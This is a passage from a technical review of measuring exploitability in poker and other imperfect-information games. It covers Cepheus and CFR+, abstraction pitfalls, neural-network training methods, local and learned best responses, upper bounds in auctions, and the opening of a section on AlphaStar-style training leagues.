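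### Making the calculation feasible for hold'em

The same method was long impractical for heads-up limit hold'em. Johanson and colleagues report that the game has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. A computer checking three billion states per second would need about ten years to visit each one. The researchers reduced the computation in four ways without changing the result.

The largest speedup came from walking through a tree of public information, which contains only the bets and the shared cards. A player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands. The opponent's reach probabilities do not depend on which hand the player holds, except that the opponent cannot hold any of the same cards, so the program can look up the opponent's policy once and use the result for every hand. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

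The second speedup was at the showdown, where the players compare hands. Once the five shared cards are known, each player has 1,081 possible hands, so comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. Sorting the hands by strength avoids most of these steps. The program moves up the sorted list, keeping running totals of how likely the opponent is to hold a weaker, equal or stronger hand, and corrects for hands that share a card. This made the showdown calculation 7.7 times faster.

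The program also treated suits as interchangeable where they made no strategic difference and split the remaining tree among many processors. Johanson and colleagues used about ten years of processor time in total to evaluate more than three dozen policies.

Before this work, no one had measured how much a serious entrant in the Annual Computer Poker Competition could lose in the worst case. The scores given earlier for Hyperborean, Rockhopper and PULPO came from these calculations. Even Hyperborean, which had the lowest score of the three at 135 mbb/h, was far from equilibrium.

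### When solving an abstraction makes a policy worse

The competition programs' developers looked for an equilibrium of an abstraction, a smaller version of the full game that merges similar cards or allows fewer bet sizes. But the opponent in an abstraction is also restricted, so a policy can get better at beating that opponent while becoming easier for an opponent in the full game to beat.

A simplified version of Kuhn poker shows the problem. Suppose player 1 cannot tell a queen from a king, while player 2 sees its own card as usual. Abstractions normally restrict both players, but restricting one is enough here. Player 2 follows its equilibrium policy for the real game except in how often it bluffs with a jack.

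| How often player 2 bluffs with a jack | Exploitability in the simplified game | Exploitability in real Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 1/3 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0.056 |

In the simplified game, player 1 is more willing to call with a card that might be a king, so player 2 should bluff less. In the real game, a player with a queen knows it does not have a king. If player 2 bluffs with only one jack in six, player 1 can fold its queens and lose less than it would at equilibrium. An algorithm that gradually reduced the bluffing rate from 1/2 to 1/6 would improve steadily in the simplified game, but it would pass the real game's equilibrium on the way.

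Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in hold'em. As an algorithm continued to solve an abstraction, the policy's exploitability inside the abstraction kept falling, but its exploitability in the full game fell at first and then rose. This resembles overfitting, where a model continues to improve on its training data while getting worse on new data.

Earlier experiments in toy poker games had shown that making an abstraction more detailed can increase exploitability. Johanson and colleagues found that more detailed abstractions did generally bring policies closer to equilibrium in hold'em. However, lower exploitability did not always lead to better tournament results.

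### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

Cepheus, announced in 2015, avoided the problem by solving heads-up limit hold'em without an abstraction. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) used to build it.

CFR is a self-play method based on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned so far by using the best single policy in every round. It tracks a version of regret for every action at every information set and chooses actions with higher regret more often. CFR+, the version behind Cepheus, resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that did badly early on can recover quickly.

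Regret is closely connected to exploitability. Let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the players' average policies over many rounds. The best single policy for player 1 over those rounds is a best response to π̄₂, and the same holds for player 2. When we add the two players' average regrets in a zero-sum game, the payoffs they actually received cancel, leaving

average regret₁ + average regret₂ = u₁(b₁, π̄₂) + u₂(π̄₁, b₂) = NashConv

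If both players' average regrets shrink to zero, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. The final policies in a CFR run are not generally guaranteed to do so.

Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging those that differ only by symmetry. That was about a thousand times more than in any imperfect-information game solved before. Uncompressed, the policy and regrets would have taken up 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues compressed them to less than 11 terabytes and ran the computation on 200 machines with 24 cores each.

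The final policy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h, less than 1 percent of Hyperborean's. The two best-response payoffs also bound the game value within an interval about 2 mbb/h wide, narrow enough to prove that the dealer has the advantage.

A policy with an exploitability above zero is not an exact solution. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a person could not detect the difference in a lifetime of play. In the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling asks readers to imagine someone who knows the best response to Cepheus, never makes a mistake, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a day off.

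A lifetime of play comes to 61.32 million hands. A single hand's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 thousandths of a big blind (mbb), so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of 5,000/√61,320,000 ≈ 0.64 mbb per hand (mbb/h). For the player to be 95 percent confident of having an edge, the average winnings must be at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero, or about 1.05 mbb/h. Bowling and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 1 mbb/h.

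Against Cepheus, the perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over its lifetime, with a standard deviation of about 39,000 and roughly a 6 percent chance of finishing behind. By the same calculation, a best responder to Hyperborean could expect to reach the 95 percent level in about 3,700 hands, or less than 19 hours of play.

The lifetime standard is a reasonable way to decide whether a remaining error matters to a human player, but it depends on how fast people play. A computer playing 1,000 hands per second would finish a human lifetime's worth of hands in about 17 hours. The exploitability figure is more fundamental because it does not depend on how long anyone plays.

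Bowling and colleagues also claim only to have *weakly* solved the game, meaning that their policy secures the game value from the start of the game. A *strong* solution would secure the best result from every legal position. They point out that this is not well defined in imperfect-information games, where a mid-game position has no unique value. Cepheus's score therefore does not rule out poor replies to bets that a good opponent would never make.

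### Exact scores for neural networks

Basic CFR stores a separate entry for each information set, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that has to generalize to situations it has never seen. For years, researchers measured the exact exploitability of these networks mainly in tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in such games depends on learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. In a large game, the network has to play well in a vast number of situations it never visited in training.

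They wrote fast exploitability calculations for five larger games. Four are the classical and "abrupt" versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player learns that a cell is occupied only by trying to use it, and then chooses another cell in the classical version or loses the turn in the abrupt version. The fifth is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. In all five games, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

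| Game | Information sets | Game value for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Limit hold'em has over ten million times more information sets than any of these games, but researchers could still compute its exact scores in 2011. This was possible because every bet in poker is public, so one walk through the public tree can cover all the private hands at once. In dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, the moves themselves are secret, so an outside observer would see almost nothing.

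Rudolph and colleagues used a compact representation called the sequence form. Player 1's policy is a list x with an entry for each sequence of actions the player could take, and each entry is the product of those actions' probabilities. Player 2's policy is a similar list y. If A is a table of payoffs weighted by the probabilities of chance events, player 1's average payoff is xᵀAy. Computing Ay weights all the hidden positions by player 2's policy in one step, and the program can then find player 1's best response by working backwards. The calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on an ordinary computer, whereas OpenSpiel's standard best-response code ran out of memory on all five games.

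Rudolph and colleagues compared seven training algorithms. PPO, PPG and MMD are generic policy-gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat actions that turned out well. NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER adapt algorithms from game theory (fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, respectively). R-NaD is a specialized policy-gradient method that researchers had used to master the board game Stratego.

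For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, with three training runs each, then trained the best five ten more times each. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. None of the four specialized algorithms outperformed the generic ones. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to the generic algorithms in a few cases, while ESCHER was not competitive in any game. The generic algorithms also won or drew their matches against the specialized ones.

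PSRO's scores were especially poor. In the four board games, its median exploitability over the 50 combinations of settings was between 0.989 and 1. At the maximum of 1, a best responder wins every game from both seats. Training each of PSRO's best responses for much longer did not help. In classical dark hex, PSRO found an exact equilibrium with a few of the combinations, but only in some runs.

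Classical dark hex is an unusual test because the first player has a policy that always wins. The second player's game value is −1, the worst possible result, so any second-player policy, even random play, has an exploitability of zero. The score therefore reflects only how well the first player plays.

Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have underestimated the generic methods by using too small a bonus for keeping the policy random. The size of this bonus has a large effect on exploitability. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. These small defaults suit single-player problems, where a trained policy needs to be random less often than in these games.

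The comparison is limited. Four of the five games are similar, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one algorithm from each of the three game-theoretic families, which have dozens of variants. They searched for settings near the defaults and stopped every run at 10 million steps, although early tests suggested all the algorithms were still improving. They therefore present their results as evidence for the generic methods, not proof.

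### How low the scores are now

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) tests a new policy-gradient method, VRPO, on three of the same games. PPO judges an action partly by what happened later in the game, which depends on the later actions the policy randomly chose. VRPO averages over the possible later actions to reduce this noise. The table gives average exploitability with the standard settings. IPPO and MAPPO are multiplayer versions of PPO.

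| Game | VRPO | MAPPO | IPPO | MMD | PPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.079 | 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.124 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| Liar's dice | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.116 |

Dark hex has no draws, so an exploitability of 0.079 means a perfect opponent who alternated seats would win about 54 percent of games. Fan and Farina count 52.4 million information sets in their liar's dice, over three times as many as Rudolph and colleagues, so the two papers' scores for that game may not be comparable.

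Fan and Farina report that VRPO's exploitability was more than 15 percent lower than every other method's, but their own tests of different settings suggest a smaller advantage. They used the same randomness penalty for all five methods. That value was the best they tried for VRPO, but the other methods usually did better with half as much. If each method uses its best value from those tests, VRPO's exploitability is lower than its nearest rival's by about 9 percent in dark hex, 14 percent in tic-tac-toe and 3 percent in liar's dice.

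Methods that store a separate entry for every information set still do much better than the networks when the game is small enough. After 512 iterations, the best CFR variants that Rudolph and colleagues tested scored about 0.0006 in abrupt dark hex and 0.0004 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, more than 100 times lower than VRPO. The formula given for the CFR scores omits the usual division by two, so the true difference may be larger. The computing budgets were not equal, but the comparison shows that much of the networks' exploitability comes from how they learn rather than from the difficulty of the games.

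Some of this exploitability may come from the randomness bonus. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that MMD is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. MMD's exploitability may therefore stay above zero however long it trains. R-NaD avoids this in theory by periodically updating its reference policy.

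NashDreamer aims to reduce the number of real games needed for training. It learns a model of the game's rules from real play and then trains in games simulated with that model. Holeček and Lisý measured NashConv in five games and found that, early in training, NashDreamer produced better policies than ordinary methods given the same number of real games.

*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure exact exploitability in much longer games. The researchers start with a small game such as Kuhn poker and replace each decision with a navigation task. To bet, for example, the player has to walk to a particular place on a grid. The researchers can convert the trained policy back into an equivalent policy for the original small game and compute its exploitability there.

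Lanier and colleagues used these games to test whether a network learns faster if some training games begin partway through, from positions in recorded games. The network reached lower exploitability for the same amount of computing, but the method can lead to the wrong equilibrium because the positions reflect how the recorded players behaved, which can change the reach probabilities. If those players often bluffed with a jack in Kuhn poker, for example, a network trained from their positions could learn to call too often with a queen. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by telling the network whether each game had started from the beginning.

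### Where exact scores stop

Fan and Farina say that 3 × 3 dark hex and liar's dice with two five-sided dice are the largest versions for which they had the computing power to calculate exact scores. They judged VRPO by matches against other programs in no-limit hold'em and the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, which has at least 10⁵³ information sets. Lanier and colleagues likewise describe exact calculation as infeasible in large-scale games, and their own method works only because each long game contains a small one.

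An exact score also requires the policy's action probabilities at every information set. Fan and Farina obtained them by running the network on each one in turn. Obtaining them would take far longer for a program that searches ahead before every move, because each information set would need its own search.

The score applies only to the exact policy tested, and developers sometimes change how a network chooses its actions after training. Fan and Farina computed exploitability with the network's full randomness. For Dou Dizhu, they had it always choose its most likely action, and for no-limit hold'em, they removed most of the randomness. Removing randomness can eliminate poor moves left over from the randomness bonus, but it can also make a policy predictable. A network that has learned to play rock with probability 0.34, and paper and scissors with probability 0.33 each, has an exploitability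 of 0.01 in rock-paper-scissors. If it always chose its most likely move, rock, its exploitability would be 1.

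## Bounds from search and learned best responses

No-limit hold'em and Go are too large for anyone to compute an exact best response. Researchers can still build an opponent to beat a particular policy and measure how much that opponent wins.

### What an opponent's winnings prove

A best response does at least as well against a policy as any other opponent, so any legal opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. In poker, if an opponent alternates seats and wins 300 mbb/h on average, the policy's exploitability is at least 300 mbb/h.

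An opponent's winnings give no upper bound on a policy's exploitability. An opponent who wins nothing may have met a very good policy, or may just play badly. Someone who always folds will lose money to Cepheus, the nearly perfect limit hold'em program, and also to a program that always calls. Exploitability is never negative, so we learn nothing about it from an opponent who loses on average.

When several opponents have played the same policy, the largest winnings by any of them give the best lower bound on its exploitability. Winnings over a limited number of hands depend partly on luck, so the bound holds only with some level of confidence.

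### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, a method for finding a lower bound on a program's exploitability in no-limit hold'em. The method plays ordinary hands against the program and needs only a short calculation to choose each action.

The method keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 private hands the program might hold. At the start, all the hands that don't include the method's own cards are equally likely. Each time the program acts, the method updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

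new probability of hand h ∝ old probability of h × probability that the program takes this action with h

It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

To choose its own action, the method looks one action ahead. It assumes that the program might fold immediately, but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end of the hand. Let P be the size of the pot and c the amount needed to call. Let w be the method's probability of winning, averaged over all the shared cards that could still come. Folding counts as 0, and calling is worth

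w × P − (1 − w) × c

Suppose the method instead calls and raises by a further amount a, and the program folds with probability f. A program that stays in probably has a better hand, so the method recalculates its probability of winning as w′. The raise is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

The method compares these values for every bet size it is allowed to use and takes the best action.

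For example, suppose all the shared cards are out and the pot is 10 big blinds. The program is equally likely to have a strong hand, which beats the method's hand, or a weak one, which loses to it. The program checks, which it does with 20 percent of its strong hands and 80 percent of its weak ones. The probability that it has a strong hand falls from 50 to 20 percent, so checking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 big blinds to the method.

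If the method bets 10, the program will fold half its weak hands and none of its strong ones. This makes f = 0.4 and w′ = 2/3, and the bet is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × [2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 10] = 10

A bet of 100 would make the program fold every weak hand, but the method would lose 100 to every strong one. That bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the method bets 10.

The method needs a program's action probabilities only in the hands the program plays, so it can test programs that search before each action, which are too slow for an exact calculation. Some of these programs compute their policy for all possible private hands at once. If the method evaluates n bet sizes, testing such a program takes about n + 1 times as long as an ordinary match.

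### How the method can miss an easy profit

Lisý and Bowling first tried the method on a program that always calls. With 200 big blinds per player, the best response is to wait for the last card and go all in whenever the chance of winning is above one half. This happens in half the hands, and the best responder wins three-quarters of them, for an average profit of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

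When Lisý and Bowling allowed the method only to fold or call, it won nothing. When they also allowed pot-sized and all-in bets, it won 34 big blinds per hand. It went all in as soon as it was slightly ahead, although waiting for more cards would have won more. When they made it check or call for the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 49 big blinds per hand.

Local best response can do worse when it has more options because it judges each one by a rough guess about the rest of the hand, whereas a true best response can never do worse because it can ignore the extra options.

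### Programs that did worse than folding

Lisý and Bowling tested four no-limit programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all of which had solved an abstraction of the game. The table gives the method's average winnings in mbb/h under different restrictions. The 56 bets range from 5 percent of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus an all-in bet.

| Allowed actions | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
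|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet or all-in, in the last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Fold, call or 56 bets, in every round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Fold, call or 56 bets, in the last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

With 97.5 percent confidence, the exploitability of each of the four poker programs was over 3,180 milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, so each program would lose more than four times that amount against its worst-case opponent.

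The competition results did not show this. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in 2016, and every match among the top three programs had a margin under 24 mbb/h. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested because its developers could not take part in time. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, since its developers had removed much of its randomness to save disk space.

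Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, yet local best response won less from Act1 than from Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable program in their experiments. This matches the winnings, but both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so a better opponent might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

Most of the losses seem to come from merging similar cards. The programs' abstractions almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, yet the programs still lost thousands of mbb/h when the method used only those bets. Bets from outside the abstraction added much less. The method won 4,743 mbb/h from the 2013 version of Hyperborean with the program's own bet sizes and 5,062 mbb/h with the 56 bets. Against the 2014 version, the additional sizes didn't help.

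### Losing to an exploitable program

Lisý and Bowling also tested a large program that did not merge any cards. It had solved a game with 100 big blinds per player in which players could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all in. This game was small enough for them to compute an exact best response, so they could compare local best response with the true worst case.

| Opponent | Bet sizes | Winnings (mbb/h) |
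|---|---|---|
| Local best response | The program's own | −536 |
| True best response | The program's own | 90 |
| Local best response | 56 bets, last two rounds only | 2,403 |

When local best response used the program's own bet sizes, it lost heavily to the program, even though a perfect opponent could have won. Anyone who took that result as an estimate of exploitability would have concluded that the program was unbeatable.

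The exact figure of 90 was also a misleading guide to the full game. Once the method could use other bet sizes, it won more than 26 times as much with the same crude rule. It won 1,849 with just a minimum bet, an all-in bet and bets of two, four and eight times the pot.

The program was vulnerable because it had no policy for unfamiliar bets and responded to each one as if it were the most similar bet it knew. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the opponent bets 20, but the program responds as if the bet were 10. With a hand that wins 36 percent of the time, calling a bet of 10 is worth 0.36 × 20 − 0.64 × 10 = 0.8 big blinds. Calling the actual bet is worth 0.36 × 30 − 0.64 × 20 = −2 big blinds, so the program should fold.

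A softer form of translation, which chooses randomly between similar bets, reduced the method's winnings only to 1,981 ± 224 mbb/h.

### DeepStack

Lisý and Bowling concluded that no-limit programs would need a substantially different design to come close to equilibrium. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that works out its strategy at each decision instead of preparing a complete policy in advance. The program looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what every private hand would be worth at that point. It starts from the actual cards and bets, so it never has to translate an unfamiliar bet into a familiar one.

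Local best response found no positive lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability under any of the restrictions that Moravčík and colleagues tried, and it lost more than 350 mbb/h. They suggest that either DeepStack is substantially less exploitable than the earlier programs or finding its weaknesses requires looking further ahead.

The second explanation is plausible because the program with unmerged cards beat the method by even more than DeepStack did and was still exploitable. But that program lost heavily when the method used other bet sizes, while DeepStack did not. The test is therefore good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large, easily found errors of its predecessors. It does not set an upper limit on how much a better opponent, perhaps one that plans over several betting rounds, could win.

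### Learning a best response

Local best response assumes that players will check and call for the rest of the hand. This assumption works fairly well in poker but has no obvious equivalent in chess or Go. Timbers and colleagues developed a more general method, ISMCTS-BR, which replaces it with a deeper search and a trained neural network.

Before each action, the learned opponent simulates many continuations of the game. If the game has hidden information, such as cards, the opponent first samples it using the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. In each simulation, the tested policy chooses its moves, while the search tries moves for the learned opponent. The search favors moves that the network rates highly or that have rarely been tried. At a new position, the search uses the network's estimate of the payoff. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the result and to imitate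 the search's choices, which makes later searches more accurate.

If the tested program is slow or researchers can see only its moves, they can train a network to imitate it and use that network in the search simulations. A poor imitation makes the learned opponent weaker, but the opponent's winnings against the real program are still a valid lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The method needs far more computing power than local best response. Each experiment used about 128 specialized chips to play games and four more to train the network.

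### Comparison with known values

Timbers and colleagues checked the method against policies whose exploitability they already knew. The table shows their results for three simple policies in limit hold'em, with their NashConv figures halved to give exploitability in mbb/h.

| Policy | Learned best response | Local best response | Exact exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 | 750 | 750 |
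| Always calls | 1,135 | 1,155 | 1,165 |
| Acts at random | 3,980 | 2,845 | 4,400 |

Local best response did slightly better than the learned best response against the policy that always calls, because its assumption about how that policy plays was exactly right. Against random play, it won 65 percent of the possible amount, compared with 90 percent for the learned best response. In no-limit hold'em, the learned best response won 47.9 big blinds per hand from a policy that calls half the time and raises half the time, compared with 24.4 in the best published result for local best response.

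These policies play the same way whatever cards they hold, so Timbers and colleagues also tested rough equilibrium policies in several small games. They stopped the equilibrium-finding algorithm CFR+ after 10 iterations, which left the policies exploitable. The learned opponent won between 94.9 and 99.9 percent of what an exact best response would have won.

The comparison gives reason to trust the method for weak policies and small games, but less reason to trust it for strong programs in large games, where exact values are unavailable and the method is most useful.

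The learned opponent won 1,259 mbb/h from a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot program, while local best response had won 4,020 from the original. Local best response benefited from a rule that made it wait until the third betting round, and its published results without that rule were 522 and 763. Unless the reconstruction differed greatly from the original, the learned opponent won less than a third of the winnings available.

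### Strong opponents in Go

Timbers and colleagues then tested two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games through self-play and searches before each move. One version learned to evaluate Go positions from the final result of each game. The other, TD25, learned partly from its own evaluation 25 steps later. TD25 won about 77 percent of its games against the first version.

The learned opponent won roughly 40 percent of its games against TD25 and 20 percent against the other version. Timbers and colleagues conclude that TD25 was more exploitable, even though it beat the other version head-to-head.

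The evidence for this ranking is weak. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an opponent who wins 40 percent of its games averages −0.2, and one who wins 20 percent averages −0.6. A best responder who plays each color half the time would average at least 0, so neither result gives a useful lower bound on exploitability or shows which program is more exploitable.

Timbers and colleagues raised the opponent's win rate to around 90 percent by training it first against a weaker AlphaZero. They started AlphaZero at one visit, which made it examine fewer positions before each move, and gradually raised the number to the usual 800. The resulting win rate would put AlphaZero's exploitability at 0.8 or more if the opponent played both colors equally often. AlphaZero itself had not changed, so the earlier win rates had reflected the opponent's failure to learn.

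The easier start probably helped because the learner could win some games early. A learner that loses nearly every game gets almost the same payoff whatever it tries, so it learns little about which moves are better.

### How hard an exploit is to find

A strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns, so Timbers and colleagues also look at how hard a policy is to exploit. They compare two Leduc poker policies with nearly equal exploitability. One always folds and has an exploitability of 1, and the other, which CFR+ produced in seven iterations, has an exploitability of 1.01. The training curves show that the CFR+ policy was harder to exploit, as expected, since an opponent has to learn how it plays different cards.

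This measure is closer to the practical risk than exploitability alone. It is also related to judging a policy against opponents with limited computing power, as in the factoring game described earlier.

The main weakness of measuring how much training it takes to exploit a policy is that the result depends on the learner. AlphaZero looked hard to beat until Timbers and colleagues started training the learner against an easier version of it. The training one method needs is only an upper bound on the least effort required, because a better method might find the same exploit faster. The effort can also fall sharply after the first success, since anyone who learns a line that beats a chess program can repeat it without any training.

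Timbers and colleagues note that worst-case results may be less relevant if opponents have little chance to probe the policy. An estimate of the effort needed to exploit a policy should therefore state the learning method, the computing budget and what the learner could see of the policy.

Testers can also make errors easier to find by choosing the situations in which a program plays. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method used to test TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. MADRID repeatedly alters the starting situation and keeps the ones in which TiZero does especially badly compared with other existing policies. A large gap in one of these situations does not show that TiZero is highly exploitable from kickoff, because an opponent would first have to steer the game into that situation.

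### Training a policy to lower the estimate

A learned best response can also be used in training. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) train a policy to reduce its estimated NashConv while a neural network learns responses that increase it.

The difficulty appears in a game where player 1 chooses a number x, player 2 chooses a number y, and player 1 wins xy from player 2. At equilibrium, both choose zero. But if each player keeps adjusting its number in whichever direction currently increases its payoff, the two numbers circle around zero without reaching it. Whenever x changes sign, player 2 has to learn the opposite response.

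Martin and Sandholm give the best-response network the current policy as an input, so it can learn different responses to different policies and reuse an old one when it becomes relevant again. Their second method keeps several candidate responses and uses the best of them at each step. Both methods outperformed earlier ones in games with continuous choices, such as bids or quantities.

The estimate is only a lower bound on exploitability, so it can fall either because the policy is getting closer to equilibrium or because the policy is moving into a region where the best-response network responds badly. Testing the finished policy against a separately trained opponent can help distinguish the two cases.

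### Upper bounds

An upper bound has to cover every policy an opponent could use, including those that no one has tried. One approach is to derive it from how the tested policy was produced. Moravčík and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for DeepStack's general algorithm:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is a limit on the error in the network's estimates, T is the number of CFR iterations used for each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Halving the second term requires four times as many iterations.

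The theorem does not apply to the version of DeepStack that played poker. To act fast enough, that version looked ahead using only folds, calls, two or three bet sizes and all-in bets, which breaks the assumptions of the proof. Even without this shortcut, ε would be hard to determine, because a test on sample positions cannot rule out a larger error elsewhere.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so bidders have a reason to offer less than the item is worth to them. In *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) developed a way to compute an upper bound on how much any bidder could gain by bidding differently. They point out that a learned best response cannot verify an approximate equilibrium, since it gives only a lower bound on this gain.

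One method for auctions starts with samples of each bidder's value for the item and their bid. It calculates how much a bidder would have gained on average by switching to each of a finite set of alternative bids. A proof then bounds how far the largest of these average gains could be from the largest gain possible.

The second step is necessary because a small change in a bid can make the payoff jump. Suppose an item is worth 0.6 to a bidder whose only rival always bids 0.501. If we check bids at intervals of 0.1, a bid of 0.5 loses and a bid of 0.6 wins but makes no profit. The best gain we find is therefore zero, even though a bid of 0.502 would have made a profit of 0.098.

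Missing a bid between two points matters less when rival bids are well spread out, because a small change in the bid then changes the chance of winning only slightly. Pieroth and Sandholm ensure this by requiring that bids change neither too quickly nor too slowly as a bidder's value for the item changes. If bidders with very different values made nearly the same bid, many jumps would fall close together.

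When the bidders' values are independent, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, and the guarantee holds for every value a bidder could place on the item. When one bidder's value carries information about the others', Pieroth and Sandholm group samples with similar values. This adds another error, and the guarantee covers only the bidder's average gain.

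An upper bound is guaranteed only if its proof is correct. An earlier paper, which Sandholm co-wrote, claimed a guarantee for values that are not independent, but the result was withdrawn after Pieroth and Sandholm found that it overlooked how bids can depend on a bidder's value.

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) extends verification to auctions held one after another. As in poker, a policy that is nearly optimal in a simplified version of the game can leave much more to gain from switching policies in the full game. The paper proves that computing best responses at a finite number of points is enough to bound the gain from switching to any other policy in the full game.

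A similar bound for no-limit hold'em would require a manageable set of opponent policies that provably includes one close to the best response. A set that looks reasonable can leave out opponents that win far more. Against Lisý and Bowling's program with unmerged cards, no opponent limited to the program's own bet sizes could win more than 90 mbb/h, but a simple opponent using other sizes won 2,403 mbb/h.

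## Exploiters used in training: AlphaStar's league

A policy can learn from an opponent that beats it, because training against that opponent rewards the policy for correcting its mistakes. Several training methods repeatedly find an opponent that beats the current policy and add it to the training games. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II.

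### Why self-play can cycle

In the simplest form of self-play, a policy trains only against its latest copy. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy can then move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the previous one, so training seems to be going well even when the policy is back where it started.

Such cycles happen because the policy forgets how to beat opponents it no longer meets. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a related problem in StarCraft, where some strategies are easier to improve than others. Training concentrates on the easy ones, so the policy gets worse at the rest from lack of practice. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units, for example, will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, so it may give them up before it learns to use them well.

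### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, deals with forgetting by having a player choose, in each round, a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far.

Suppose two players both start with rock, and switch to a new move whenever two moves look equally good. Both will play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, and then paper. After 10 rounds, each player has played rock four times and the other moves three times each. A policy that mixes the moves in these proportions has an exploitability of 0.1. After 100 rounds, the exploitability is 0.01.

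The players never stop cycling, and a player who always repeated the move from any one round would still have an exploitability of 1. Only their average strategy approaches equilibrium, as in CFR.

Fictitious self-play, the deep-learning version of fictitious play, trains a network against randomly chosen past versions of itself. DeepMind found that this was not enough to produce strong StarCraft policies.

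### Double oracle and PSRO

The double oracle algorithm also adds best responses one at a time, but it does not weight them equally. It works as follows:

1. Keep a short list of policies for each player, and calculate the payoff for every pairing.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game in which players can use only the listed policies.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's equilibrium policy, choosing from every policy in the full game.
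4. If either best response earns more than the player's current policy, add it to the list and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

When the algorithm stops, neither player can gain by switching to any other policy, so it has found an equilibrium of the full game. The table shows what happens in rock-paper-scissors if both lists start with rock.

| Listed policies | Equilibrium of the smaller game | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
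|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each move one-third of the time | Any move | 0 |

Exploitability stays at its maximum until the last missing policy is added to the list, so a run that ends early may not reduce it at all.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced in 2017, adapt the double oracle algorithm to games too large for exact best responses. PSRO trains a neural network to find each response and estimates the payoffs from sample matches. Researchers can choose how much each new policy trains against each of the earlier ones. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play, equilibrium weights give double oracle, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives something close to self-play.

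Because the responses are approximate, PSRO loses double oracle's guarantee. If training fails to find a better response, there may still be one.

### Gaps inside a population

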